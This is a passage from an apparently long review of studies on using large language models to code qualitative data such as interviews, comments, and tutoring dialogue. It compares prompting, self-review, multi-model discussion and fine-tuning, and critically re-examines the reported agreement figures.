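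The steps were only part of the change. Before the scored cases, a researcher took ChatGPT through three training cases, asked it to support each label with evidence, pointed out contradictory evidence when it was wrong, and had it draw up rules of thumb. In one published exchange, ChatGPT coded a dispute between a union and the government as labor, the researcher replied that "coal mines is the operative word", and ChatGPT changed the label to energy. The hint conveyed a convention of the human coders, which ChatGPT couldn't have worked out by reasoning more carefully about the summary. It isn't clear from the paper whether ChatGPT received such hints on cases that counted towards the 0.74.

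The models and data also make it hard to tell how much the four steps helped. The step-by-step runs used several models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, and o1 reasons before it answers even when not prompted to. During development, the researchers also had ChatGPT label the whole dataset, compare its labels with the human ones and write coding instructions based on its mistakes. They later drew the scored cases from the same dataset. The result is still good evidence that brief training with feedback can help a model a great deal.

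Older results show that asking for an explanation can also lower accuracy. When Atreja and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain its answers, accuracy rose from 60 to 64 percent on the tweets and hardly changed on toxic comments, but it fell from 67 to 55 percent on headlines and from 46 to 36 percent on the sentiment of film reviews. The share of reviews that GPT-3.5 labelled neutral rose from 20 to 54 percent, although people had labelled only 18 percent as neutral.

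These explanations probably came after the labels, because the team extracted each label by discarding everything that followed the word "explanation". If so, the results aren't evidence against asking for reasoning before the label. They show that a seemingly harmless request for an explanation can change the labels, perhaps because a neutral label is easier to defend. GPT-3.5 was much weaker than GPT-4, so the size of these effects is mainly of historical interest, but checking the totals for each code is still worthwhile.

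Stated reasons can be useful even when they don't improve agreement. Chin-Purcell and colleagues had GPT-4 explain every code and rate its own certainty as high, medium or low. Two reviewers then judged whether each code and its explanation were reasonable given the codebook. They accepted 82 percent of the high-certainty codes and 45 percent of the medium-certainty ones. A team with little time could check the medium-certainty codes first, but if it checked only those, it would miss the nearly one in five high-certainty codes that the reviewers rejected. The reviewers had helped develop the method and could see GPT-4's explanations, so they may have been generous.

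### Roles and answer formats

Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert. This could steer it towards a specialist meaning of a word, but there is very little evidence that it improves coding. Hila and Hauser told ChatGPT in all four of their conditions that it was a social scientist with a law degree and a PhD, so the role can't explain the differences between conditions. The role also wasn't enough to produce good results when the prompt otherwise contained only topic names.

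Reich and colleagues designed a better test, in which they gave the models no role, the role of a scientist or the role of a chatbot. They combined these with other changes to make 864 prompts, and had two small Mistral models decide whether online comments discussed climate change. Most of the prompts had an accuracy of around 75 percent. That is a weak result, since only 31 percent of the comments discussed climate change and always answering "no" would have scored 69 percent. Reich and colleagues also cite Lambert and colleagues (2023), who found that roles had little or no effect on newer models.

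The format of the answer has a clearer effect, at least in older models. Atreja and colleagues compared prompts that asked for a label with prompts that asked for the probability of each label. GPT-3.5 was 5 to 16 percentage points more accurate with plain labels on each of the four tasks. When they cut the prompts to about half their length without removing any information, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on three tasks and rose by about the same amount on the sentiment task. Shorter prompts therefore save money, but their effect on accuracy varies by task.

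### One code or one passage at a time

Researchers can divide the work by code, by passage or both. Giving GPT-4 one code at a time helped in Dunivin's study, probably because the model didn't have to distinguish between nine definitions. The evidence for dividing the work by passage is less consistent.

Gunes and colleagues gave the models between one and 1,000 bill titles in each prompt. In more than half of the combinations they tested, the best result came from prompts with more than one title. Putting several titles together may help a model compare them and apply the topics more consistently. But accuracy dropped noticeably at 1,000 titles, especially for GPT-4o. Batches also cost less, because one set of instructions covers many titles.

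This probably doesn't extend to longer texts. Hila and Hauser noticed that ChatGPT's labels became more generic after about 30 to 40 case summaries in the same chat. Borse and colleagues found in early trials that the models did better with one segment of student talk at a time. Neither team published scores for these comparisons, but both observations are reasons to start with small batches and check whether the later labels in a batch are worse than the earlier ones.

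Coding interviews also requires deciding where each passage begins and ends. Chin-Purcell and colleagues had 22 interviews of about an hour each, with health officials, police, community organisers and medical staff in one California county. They first refined their prompt on excerpts that the human coders had selected, so that badly divided text wouldn't interfere with their work on the wording. A program then split all the transcripts wherever the topic seemed to change, and GPT-4 received each piece along with the one before it for context.

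The prompt needed five more rounds of changes once GPT-4 was coding the automatically divided text. GPT-4 sometimes coded the previous piece instead of the current one, as it had in the tutoring study by Liu and colleagues. It also had trouble when a speaker said "we", which could mean the speaker's own organisation or the county's whole network of services. A prompt that works on well-chosen excerpts may therefore do worse on complete interviews, where nobody has selected the relevant parts.

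The final kappa was 0.66, but the scoring was lenient. GPT-4 gave each piece of text 2.3 codes on average, and the team counted a match if any of them was the code the human had chosen. The team also left out every section that only GPT-4 had coded, which made up 47 percent of the sections and 24 percent of the text. The score therefore mostly reflects recall and does not account for the many extra codes, which a researcher would have to read and remove. Coding all 22 interviews took the human team 39 hours and GPT-4 about one, but neither figure includes writing the codebook, refining the prompt or checking the results.

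### Which features are worth adding

Agreement improves most reliably when the prompt includes a definition, or at least a rule, that explains how the team uses a code. In most of the comparisons, this worked better than giving the name alone, though the gain was often only 0.05 to 0.10 in kappa. The gain should be larger when the name is misleading or the coders follow a convention that an outsider couldn't guess. Asking for a plain label instead of a probability is also a safe choice and takes no extra work.

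Examples and stated reasons improve agreement on some codes and reduce it on others. It makes sense to try them after revising the definitions, because the GPT-4.1 results suggest that reasoning from poor instructions doesn't help and may make the coding worse. The team should also compare how often the model and the human coders use each code, since changing the prompt can shift these counts a lot.

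Coding one code at a time is worth the extra cost when the definitions are long or overlap. For short texts that make sense on their own, small batches may work as well as one text per prompt. Giving the model an expert role probably does little, so there is no good reason to spend time perfecting one. If agreement is still low with a clear definition and a few well-chosen examples, the results on the security comments suggest trying a different model before writing a longer prompt.

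## What second passes, several models and training add beyond one prompt

Some errors that remain after carefully revising the prompt come from coding conventions it still leaves out. In others, the model mislabels a passage even though the prompt includes the right rule. More instructions are less likely to fix this second kind, so a team might have the model check its labels, use other models as well, or train a model on passages that people have coded.

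### Asking a model to check its own labels

In self-critique, a model labels a passage and then reviews the label in response to a second prompt. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, using emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects. In the emails, members discussed whether new projects had done well enough to leave a probationary period. Each of the six codes covered one kind of reason, such as the health of a project's community or the quality of its mentors.

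Two experts coded 120 emails and settled their disagreements to make a gold standard. GPT-4o judged one code at a time and gave brief reasons. It then coded all 3,149 emails, and one researcher checked 60 of its positive labels for each code.

| Code | Precision, 120 emails | Recall, 120 emails | F1, 120 emails | Precision, 60 checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Vitality | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
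| Corporate Involvement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Cultural Alignment | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Mentor Engagement | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Policy Compliance | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Technical and Market | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

About half of GPT-4o's labels on two codes were wrong, although the first test had looked good. That test was too small to be reliable for rare codes. For example, the 0.78 for Mentor Engagement comes from 7 correct labels out of 9. The researchers had also become stricter after seeing many emails that only debated a criterion, for instance by asking whether a requirement was really in the rules. They decided not to count such emails.

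The stricter rule explains very few of the errors on the two worst codes, though, because most of them violated the original definition. The prompt for Mentor Engagement already ruled out applying the code just because an email mentioned a mentor's opinion, but GPT-4o often didn't follow such exclusions.

The second prompt gave GPT-4o the email, the definition and its earlier reasons for the label, and asked whether those reasons came from misreading the definition or from a debate about the criterion itself. GPT-4o was supposed to keep the label if even one reason held up, but it tended to reject labels as soon as it found a bad reason. The team repeated the rule in capital letters, which helped but didn't fully fix the problem. For two codes, they also added specific warnings, for example that a long mentorship isn't necessarily a good one. They reviewed only the positive labels, about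 15 percent of the total, which kept the cost low.

The team used the review on the four codes with the most errors. The precision figures after review are calculated from the published counts for the 60 checked labels, and the F1 scores are the team's estimates for all the emails.

| Code | Precision, before and after | Correct labels the review kept | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural Alignment | 0.73, then 0.91 | 41 of 44 | 0.83, then 0.88 |
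| Mentor Engagement | 0.47, then 0.81 | 21 of 28 | 0.55, then 0.79 |
| Policy Compliance | 0.80, then 0.91 | 48 of 48 | 0.83, then 0.87 |
| Technical and Market | 0.53, then 0.81 | 30 of 32 | 0.52, then 0.69 |

The gain in precision is large, but the F1 scores for the two rare codes are too good to be true. The review can only remove labels, so it can't raise recall. On Mentor Engagement it threw away a quarter of the correct labels, and recall should have fallen by about as much. Let $p$ be the share of emails that have the code, $r$ the share that GPT-4o marks and $t$ the share that it marks correctly. Then

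$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{p + r}$$

For Mentor Engagement, $p$ is 0.04 and $r$ falls from 0.047 to 0.033, so the published F1 scores imply that $t$ rose from about 0.024 to 0.029, and recall from about 0.60 to 0.72. The likely cause is that $r$ comes from a random sample of 150 emails, in which GPT-4o marked only seven before the review and five after it, while precision comes mostly from the 60 checked labels. If the review removed labels at the same rate in both samples, F1 would end up at about 0.6 on both rare codes, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one than the published scores show.

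The precision gain may also be somewhat inflated, because Dunivin and colleagues tested the review on the same 60 labels they had used to decide which errors to warn about. They don't report trying the new warnings in the first prompt, which might have prevented some of the same errors without a second reading. The second reading itself probably did help on Mentor Engagement, since GPT-4o had already been given the exclusions it was breaking.

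### Discussion between model coders

*How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026) imitated a human coding team with two GPT-4o-mini coders. The coders labeled educational dialogue, human rights cases, comments on music, and medical abstracts, with five codes for each. They worked separately, then argued over their disagreements for up to three rounds. When they resolved a disagreement, they wrote a new rule for similar cases. At the end, they recoded everything using the discussions and the new rules.

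One argument between the models was about whether "what about negative harmony" is a real question or only a topic suggestion. A human coder might have settled this by asking what the speaker was responding to, but the models rarely produced questions and often repeated their own points.

F1 against the human labels averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. The two coders, both copies of the same model, agreed with each other much more closely, with a kappa above 0.85 on every code. Discussion can't correct a mistake that both copies make. Where they disagreed or couldn't decide, accuracy was only 0.60.

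Coding after discussion was more accurate when the arguments were long and often ended without agreement. Kim and Mitchell think such arguments clarify exactly where a code applies. Another explanation may be that coders disagree on easy codes only about the few hardest passages, where they are least likely to reach agreement. These are correlations, so they don't show whether making models argue for longer would improve the coding.

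### Why checking helped in one study and not in another

Two studies of maths tutoring appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether extra checks are worthwhile. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet assign one of eleven teaching moves to each of 1,881 tutor messages. The same model or another one then checked each label against the codebook and kept or changed it. Average kappa was 0.32 without a check, 0.64 when models checked their own labels and 0.44 when they checked each other's. Across all nine pairings of labelling and checking models, it was 0.51, 58 percent higher than without a check.

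Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, a rough measure of a model's size). Two model coders with assigned personalities, such as "bold" or "empathetic", discussed each of 579 tutoring segments, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. Across 77,273 yes-or-no decisions, discussion lowered agreement with the human labels by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points for five models and raised it by 0.1 points for the sixth. In comparisons of specific combinations of model, code and settings, 70 differences were statistically significant, and 65 of those favoured a single coder over discussion.

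Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measured success. Borchers and colleagues used raw agreement, and their eight codes each applied to only 7.6 percent of segments on average. A coder that applied no codes would have scored 92.4 percent, higher than every model with or without discussion. If discussion had helped the models find more of the right segments but also led them to mark some wrong ones, raw agreement could have fallen. The study is therefore good evidence that discussion didn't make these small models more accurate overall, but weak evidence about whether it made their coding more useful.

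The first-pass score in the other study was also strangely low. To build the gold standard, Ahtisham and colleagues had one person and Gemini code all the messages separately. A reviewer then chose between their labels wherever they differed, without knowing which coder each came from. In that single pass, Gemini matched the person on 73 percent of messages and the final gold standard on about 88 percent, which makes the low score from another single pass by the same model hard to explain. Averaging kappa over the eleven moves gives rare moves as much weight as common ones, which may explain some of the gap, but the first pass in the experiment seems to have left unusually many mistakes to fix.

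Using Gemini's labels to build the gold standard could also have favoured Gemini. The team sees no sign of this because Gemini's unchecked labels scored about the same as those of the other models. But after self-checking, Gemini had the highest average, at 0.77, followed by GPT-5 at 0.73. These two figures are also inconsistent with other results in the paper, because an overall average of 0.64 would then require Claude to average 0.42, yet the paper puts all three models above 0.60.

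The studies agree more than their main results suggest if we separate rereading the codebook from getting a second opinion. In the study by Ahtisham and colleagues, most of the benefit came from having models check their own labels against the codebook's definitions. Adding a different model helped much less, and some pairings made agreement worse. In the other study, discussion between personalities mostly provided second opinions. So a self-check against the codebook is worth trying when the first labels are poor, but there is much less reason to add a debate.

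In inductive coding, where there is no codebook to check against, a second opinion may be more useful. Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer*, had GPT-5 create codes for 39 interviews with software professionals. At first, 23.6 percent of its codes were close in meaning to a human code. A plain second pass raised this to 32.3 percent, and a pass that asked for codes of practical use raised it to 46.9 percent. However, the revised codes were also more alike, and several could match the same human code, so GPT-5 didn't necessarily find twice as many of the human ideas.

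### Fitting a prompt to one coder

If a team already has some coded passages, a program can use them to rewrite the prompt. CALICO, a tool by Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), does this with a method called ReflectAgent. A model labels the passages with the current prompt and compares its answers with the coder's. It then turns its mistakes into general rules, such as where the boundary between two labels lies, and adds them to the prompt. CALICO uses a second set of passages to guard against changes that make the labeling worse, and a third to calculate the final score.

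Yuan and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 mini on messages that people had sent to AI companion chatbots. Two trained coders had judged how much the users disclosed about themselves, and they often disagreed. On intimacy, they gave the same label to only 34.8 percent of messages, so the team treated each coder's labels as a separate gold standard. Fitting the prompt raised average accuracy over four such judgments from 58.5 to 71.5 percent for coder A and from 56.1 to 63.5 percent for coder B.

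The gains differed a lot between the coders. On whether a message was a confession, accuracy rose by 29.4 points for coder A but only 0.5 for coder B. Some of this may come from learning how often a coder uses each label, which plain accuracy rewards. To find out whether the new rules were specific to one person, the team tested both fitted prompts for intimacy against both coders:

| Prompt fitted to | Agreement with coder A | Agreement with coder B |
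|---|---|---|
| Coder A's labels | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Coder B's labels | 51.4% | 71.4% |

This test used only 35 messages, but the differences are large. Fitting the prompt to coder A seems to have made it worse at matching coder B, since the original prompt had matched coder B on 54.9 percent of a larger set of messages. If the rules had only made the codebook clearer, each prompt should have worked about equally well for both coders.

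If a team tunes its prompt on one member's labels, agreement will rise even if the rest of the team would reject that person's reading. The method can't show which coder is right about intimacy, but it could help the coders discuss it, because the rules are in plain language and each coder can read what the other counts as intimacy.

### Following the definition or the word

Fitted prompts add rules, which only helps if models follow them. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether they do, using three political science codebooks with 8 classes of protest event, 12 of political violence and 142 of party policy. They point out that researchers define "protest" differently. One well-known codebook counts rallies in support of a cause, while another excludes them. A model that relies on its general idea of a protest will misclassify these rallies under one of the two codebooks.

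All the models tested were open ones with 7 to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than GPT-4 is thought to be. With the full codebook in the prompt, the two models that were scored against human labels reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.65 on the two shorter codebooks, but only 0.15 to 0.19 on the one with 142 classes. One model coded a sentence about school funding as support for welfare, although the definition excluded education.

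Several of their tests change the codebook to see whether the labels change with it:

- Reversing the order of the classes should make no difference.
- Replacing names such as "riot" with "LABEL_1" should make no difference either, since the definitions stay the same.
- Swapping the names, so that "riot" now stands above the definition of an assassination, should change the label to match.
- Adding a rule that a class doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant should rule out that class whenever an elephant appears.

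The models were sensitive to order, did worse with neutral or swapped names, and performed poorly on the elephant rule. The swapped-name test is quite artificial, since no real codebook calls an assassination a riot. The poor performance on the elephant rule is more worrying because that rule is closer to an ordinary exclusion.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, repeated the test with swapped names on a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. It dates from December 2024, which puts it in the GPT-4 generation. The table compares it with one of the small models on 200 texts from each dataset:

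| Dataset | Mistral 7B follows the definition | Mistral 7B keeps the usual name | Llama 70B follows the definition | Llama 70B keeps the usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | 16.5% | 56.0% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Political violence | 6.0% | 15.5% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party policy | 3.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The larger model followed the swapped definitions more often on two datasets, but on all three it was much more likely to go by the familiar meaning of the name. A codebook that uses an everyday word in an unusual sense is therefore risky even with a fairly large model. Choosing a different word, as Dunivin did with "Academic Repute", is probably safer than relying on the definition to override its everyday meaning.

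Definitions still help. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four small open models could code what one political actor did to another. In the codebook, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest and ending it as yielding. Average F1 was 0.46 with only the names of the 15 categories, 0.57 with short definitions and 0.63 with examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21 percent of the labels. An older system built for this task, which uses a hand-made decision tree, reached an F1 of 0.82.

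Adding the right definition and coded examples to the prompt also left most zero-shot errors in place in a study of toxic comments. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five datasets in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*.

### Training on coded passages

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters using many correctly labeled passages, so that the model becomes more likely to produce those labels. When Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral 7B, F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82 on political violence but only from 0.65 to 0.72 on protest events. The largest relative gain was on party policy, from 0.15 to 0.38, but 0.38 is still too low for most purposes.

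Fine-tuning did little to make the models follow the codebook's definitions more closely. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on each of the three datasets, then swapped the label names again. In all six cases, the model kept to the original labels more often than before training, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Only one case showed a reliable increase in how often the model followed the swapped definitions, and that increase was 2 points. Training seems mainly to teach a model how the coders had labelled similar texts. If a team later revises a definition, it will probably have to recode the training passages.

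Learning the coders' habits can still be an advantage when the written rules are incomplete. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a published codebook on politicians who claim credit for public spending. Independent coders using it reached an alpha of only about 0.43. A trained model can learn conventions that such a codebook leaves out, although it will also learn the original coders' mistakes.

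A team can also use coded passages without changing the model, by adding the ones most similar to each new passage to the prompt. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, this raised Llama 70B's F1 from 0.70 to 0.81 on political violence and from 0.49 to 0.57 on party policy. Mistral 7B gained more, but most of its gain didn't require a language model. Giving each passage the most common label among the coded passages most similar to it recovered about 75 percent of the improvement on party policy and about 90 percent on political violence.

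Both methods need far more coded material than most prompts do. The political violence dataset had almost 21,000 coded reports for training. Halterman and Keith noticed that learning levelled off after about a tenth of them, but that would still be about 2,000 reports. Camporese and colleagues had only 263 comments in their entire security study. The chatbot study fitted its prompts with at most a few hundred coded messages, a more realistic number for a small team.

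## Where meaning is implied or themes must be built from the data

Critics often say that models miss nuance, which can refer to several different tasks. A coder may have to recognise a need that somebody only hints at, connect a remark with what the same person said a minute earlier, judge a speaker's tone, or notice that a speaker is describing a wish rather than an event. Creating codes and themes is a different task because the coder has no definitions to follow. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and later models haven't improved equally on all of them.

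### Needs that people only hint at

A refugee who says that nobody walks to the latrines after dark may be asking for protection, better latrines or both. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 150 invented answers to a question about needs that aid had not met in a refugee camp. The models had to choose each speaker's main need from nine categories: food, medical treatment, physical safety, income, education, water and sanitation, inclusivity (which covers discrimination), other needs, and unrelated answers. The team ran many of the models with several settings, which made 46 configurations. Each configuration coded every answer seven times, producing 48,300 codings, and its most frequent choice for an answer became its final label.

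The researchers decided what each speaker needed and how directly they spoke, then had Claude Opus 4.6 write the answers. To make the test harder, they asked for extra answers in an implicit style and others that were mostly off-topic. Two experienced coders labelled all the answers separately and disagreed on only 5.3 percent, for an alpha of 0.94. A lead researcher settled the disagreements.

| Alpha against the final human labels | Configurations | Examples |
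|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more ("reliable") | 32 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.92; GPT-5.4 with low reasoning, 0.90 |
| 0.67 to 0.79 ("tentative") | 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, 0.78; DeepSeek-R1, 0.71 |
| Below 0.67 ("unreliable") | 8 | GPT-4.1, 0.65; DeepSeek-V3, 0.59; Mistral Large 3, 0.17 |

GPT-4o wasn't among the models. The closest substitute, GPT-4.1, ranked 40th of 46 on a relevance score that gives partial credit for naming a secondary need. It chose the right main need in 69 percent of its codings and a category with no basis in the answer in 12 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, these figures were 93 percent and 1 percent. Much of the weakness on this task therefore seems specific to the GPT-4 generation, although Mistral Large 3, a newer model, came last.

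Marston and colleagues call the best models comparable to experienced human coders, which is slightly generous. The two coders disagreed on eight answers, so each probably differed from the final labels on about four. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed on about 11.

Many of the models have a reasoning setting, which makes them work through a problem before they answer. Marston and colleagues report that it consistently added 10 to 15 points to the relevance score, but their full results show gains of that size only for the weaker models:

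| Model | Relevance score without reasoning | Best score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 77.5 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9 | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.2 | 95.2 |

More reasoning wasn't always better either. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 at its low reasoning setting and 92.6 at its highest. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning cut codes with no basis in the answer from 11.4 percent to 0.1 percent. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, but prompting it to write out its reasons might have closed part of the gap, as it did for GPT-4 in the Du Bois study.

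### Safety, discrimination and needs outside the list

The team examined the best configuration of each of the 14 models that reached 0.80. In 36 of the answers, the speaker implied the main need or obscured it with other matters. All 14 models were right at least 81 percent of the time overall, but only four got more than 75 percent of these 36 answers right, and four got less than 65 percent. Implied needs are therefore still harder for recent models. However, some of these answers may have had no clear main need, because the instructions let Claude leave it ambiguous which of two needs was more urgent.

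Discrimination was the main need in 19 answers, and six of the 14 models got fewer than 80 percent of them right. These six tended to code the service that the speaker had been denied. If a clinic turned someone away because of their ethnicity, these models would choose medical treatment, and an aid agency might then send more medicine to a clinic that would still turn the person away. The models partly failed to infer what was implied, but they also failed to apply a written rule, because the codebook said that inclusivity covers discrimination that blocks access to other services. The test is small, however, and as few as three answers could separate a strong model (at least 18 correct) from a weak one (15 or fewer).

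At least 13 of the 14 models made disproportionately many errors on physical safety. Marston and colleagues think this is because people often describe danger indirectly but ask for food plainly. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why at least ten models also had trouble with water and sanitation, a very concrete need. Some errors had a simpler cause, as when several models chose education for answers that mentioned children but had nothing to do with learning.

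None of the 14 models was strong on "other" needs, such as clothing or electricity. They tended to assign these to the nearest named category, so anyone who uses an "other" category to find what a codebook has missed should also read a sample of the passages the model put in named categories.

Marston and several colleagues work for Kobo, whose data collection platform includes AI coding, so they have an interest in good results. The team tried to limit this risk by having the answers coded by people who had no part in writing the prompts. It also acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked eighth, may have had an advantage on text it had written. These answers may also have been easier for all the models to code than real ones. When a language model writes an indirect answer, it probably uses hints that are common in its training data, and other models will have learned the same hints.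 Real interviews also pass through interpreters, and people who fear their neighbours may say very little. The benchmark shows that recent models can recognise conventional hints in English, but not how well they would do in a camp.

### Earlier remarks, tone and wishes

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, Jennings, Zahn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a real hour-long conversation in which four second-year medical students discussed 2-Sigma, an AI tool for practising clinical cases. Three other medical students created a codebook of 49 codes from the transcript, and two of them agreed on how to apply it. GPT-4o then judged each of the 48 speaking turns against each code separately, making 2,352 decisions.

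| | GPT-4o applies the code | GPT-4o does not |
|---|---|---|
| Humans apply the code | 94 | 28 |
| Humans do not | 57 | 2,173 |

Raw agreement was 96 percent, and kappa averaged 0.71 across the codes, with 33 of 49 above 0.60. Recall, calculated from the counts, was 0.77 and precision was 0.62, so GPT-4o found most of what the humans found, but more than a third of the codes it applied were ones the humans had not applied. The kappas for single codes are very unreliable because the humans used each code only 2.5 times on average.

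The test was also easier than coding a new transcript. The codebook came from the same conversation and included example quotes from it, so it may have given GPT-4o some of the answers. Jennings and colleagues admit that the overlap could have inflated the scores, but point out that GPT-4o still missed passages that closely matched a definition.

One researcher reviewed the mistakes on codes with low agreement and found, among other patterns, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to code an idea when it continued into another turn. One student described how the simulated patient had cut her off while she was explaining a diagnosis, and GPT-4o correctly coded this as a prematurely ended encounter. In the next excerpt she added, "I was just explaining that he was having a heart attack, right?", but GPT-4o didn't apply the code. The team had already added the surrounding turns to the prompt, but this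 didn't solve the problem.

GPT-4o also confused what students suggested with what had happened. One code was for students putting together information from a patient's history, examination and tests, but GPT-4o applied it to a student who only suggested check boxes for customising them. A dean reading the results might conclude that the tool already taught a skill that students had merely asked for.

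Tone was less clear-cut. GPT-4o applied the excitement code to several long passages in which students described features they would like. The human coders hadn't marked these passages, but on rereading them, they agreed that many did sound excited. So some of GPT-4o's 57 extra marks were reasonable readings that the humans had overlooked.

Other mistakes didn't involve nuance. GPT-4o didn't apply the code for history taking to a turn containing the words "being able to practice that history-taking". Sometimes it applied a code and then gave a reason the code didn't fit. The paper doesn't count the errors by type, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from subtle meaning and how much from simple mistakes like these.

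### Later models against fresh human coders

The human coders in the 2-Sigma study had written the codebook themselves. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) also included two experienced analysts who had not written its codebook. Seven people with long-term health conditions spent two hours discussing a proposed AI tool for recommending physical activity, and a panel of researchers coded the transcript with ten codes. The two analysts, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT then applied the same codes without seeing the panel's labels. QualiGPT is the coding tool that had performed poorly with 54 labels on Discord messages.

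| Coder | Kappa with panel | Recall | AC1 with panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Human analyst 2 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| QualiGPT | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

Hill and colleagues conclude that all three systems were at least as good as the human analysts, and that ChatGPT-5 and Claude were better. They based this on AC1, which is a poor measure here because the panel applied its codes in only 7.8 percent of the possible places. A coder who left the whole transcript blank would have an AC1 of about 0.92, the same as the average of the two human analysts, and would easily pass the test, which allowed a shortfall of 0.03.

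Kappa and recall are more informative. The three systems scored between the two people on kappa, but the systems and the people all missed more than half of the passages that the panel had marked. The panel's members had reached a kappa of 0.93, partly because the second coder reviewed the first one's labels instead of starting afresh. So the study shows that later models can match people who are new to a codebook, but those people did badly on these codes.

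The gap between the systems and the people also varied by code. On the code for how people and AI interact in healthcare, the systems averaged 0.50 and the people 0.11. The people did better on seven of the other nine codes, and without the AI code they would average 0.38 and the systems 0.32. The widest proportional gap was on the code for involving patients in designing the tool, where the people scored 0.15 and the systems 0.02. Each code applied to about ten passages on average, so most of these gaps could easily be chance.

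The systems in that study marked too little, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked too much in *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues, 2026). On 31 articles, they applied 181 and 183 codes, while the human coder applied 138. Agreement (alpha) was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.51 for Gemini, compared with 0.70 between two people. The models applied the code "Better internal conditions" to 28 and 29 passages, and the human applied it to 11. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues suggest that the models code a topic whenever it appears, while people code it when it matters to the article. Coders have to judge whether a passing remark is important enough to code, and they can't do that from a definition of the topic alone.

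### Creating codes

Jennings and colleagues also had GPT-4o create its own codes for the 2-Sigma discussion. The model first summarised the transcript and then wrote one to three codes for each speaking turn, with definitions and reasons. Two of the human coders compared the results with their codebook.

| Verdict on GPT-4o's codes | Codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a human code | 43 | 31% |
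| Reasonable alternative | 36 | 26% |
| Not reasonable | 58 | 42% |

The last group is the most serious because its codes had no support in the text or made no sense. GPT-4o also found no equivalent for 21 of the 49 human codes. It was good at spotting features that students wanted, but it missed most codes about the clinical skills they had practised and about how the tool, 2-Sigma, differed from seeing real patients. The coders were medical students who had used 2-Sigma, so they had in mind a comparison that the transcript only partly spelled out.

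The prompt's instructions probably made the results worse. GPT-4o wrote 137 codes for 48 turns, or 2.9 per turn, which is close to the maximum of three. Some turns ran to 400 words, but the prompt also required at least one code for the shortest, a two-word turn that a human coder would have skipped. The two judges had written the codebook themselves and may have favored it, though they accepted 36 codes that weren't in it.

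GPT-4o's 42 percent and its kappa of 0.71 for applying codes aren't directly comparable, because the first is a rating of labels the model came up with itself and the second is agreement over thousands of yes-or-no decisions, corrected for chance. Still, GPT-4o was clearly more useful on the same transcript with a codebook than without one.

People don't agree closely on new codes either. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to write a code for each of 15 sentences, then rate one another's codes and those of six models. The models got better ratings on easy sentences and the experts on difficult ones. Agreement was very low, with an alpha of 0.2. All six models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about GPT-4. Five of them had learned from 900 agreed labels of the same kind, while the experts had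 seen none.

One of the easy sentences was about asking a voice assistant for the weather. The agreed label was "weather", and models wrote codes such as "weather forecast". The experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command". Parfenova and colleagues say the experts were overcomplicating, but whether they were depends on the study's purpose. A researcher who wants to know how people use voice assistants would learn more from "functional usage" than from "weather".

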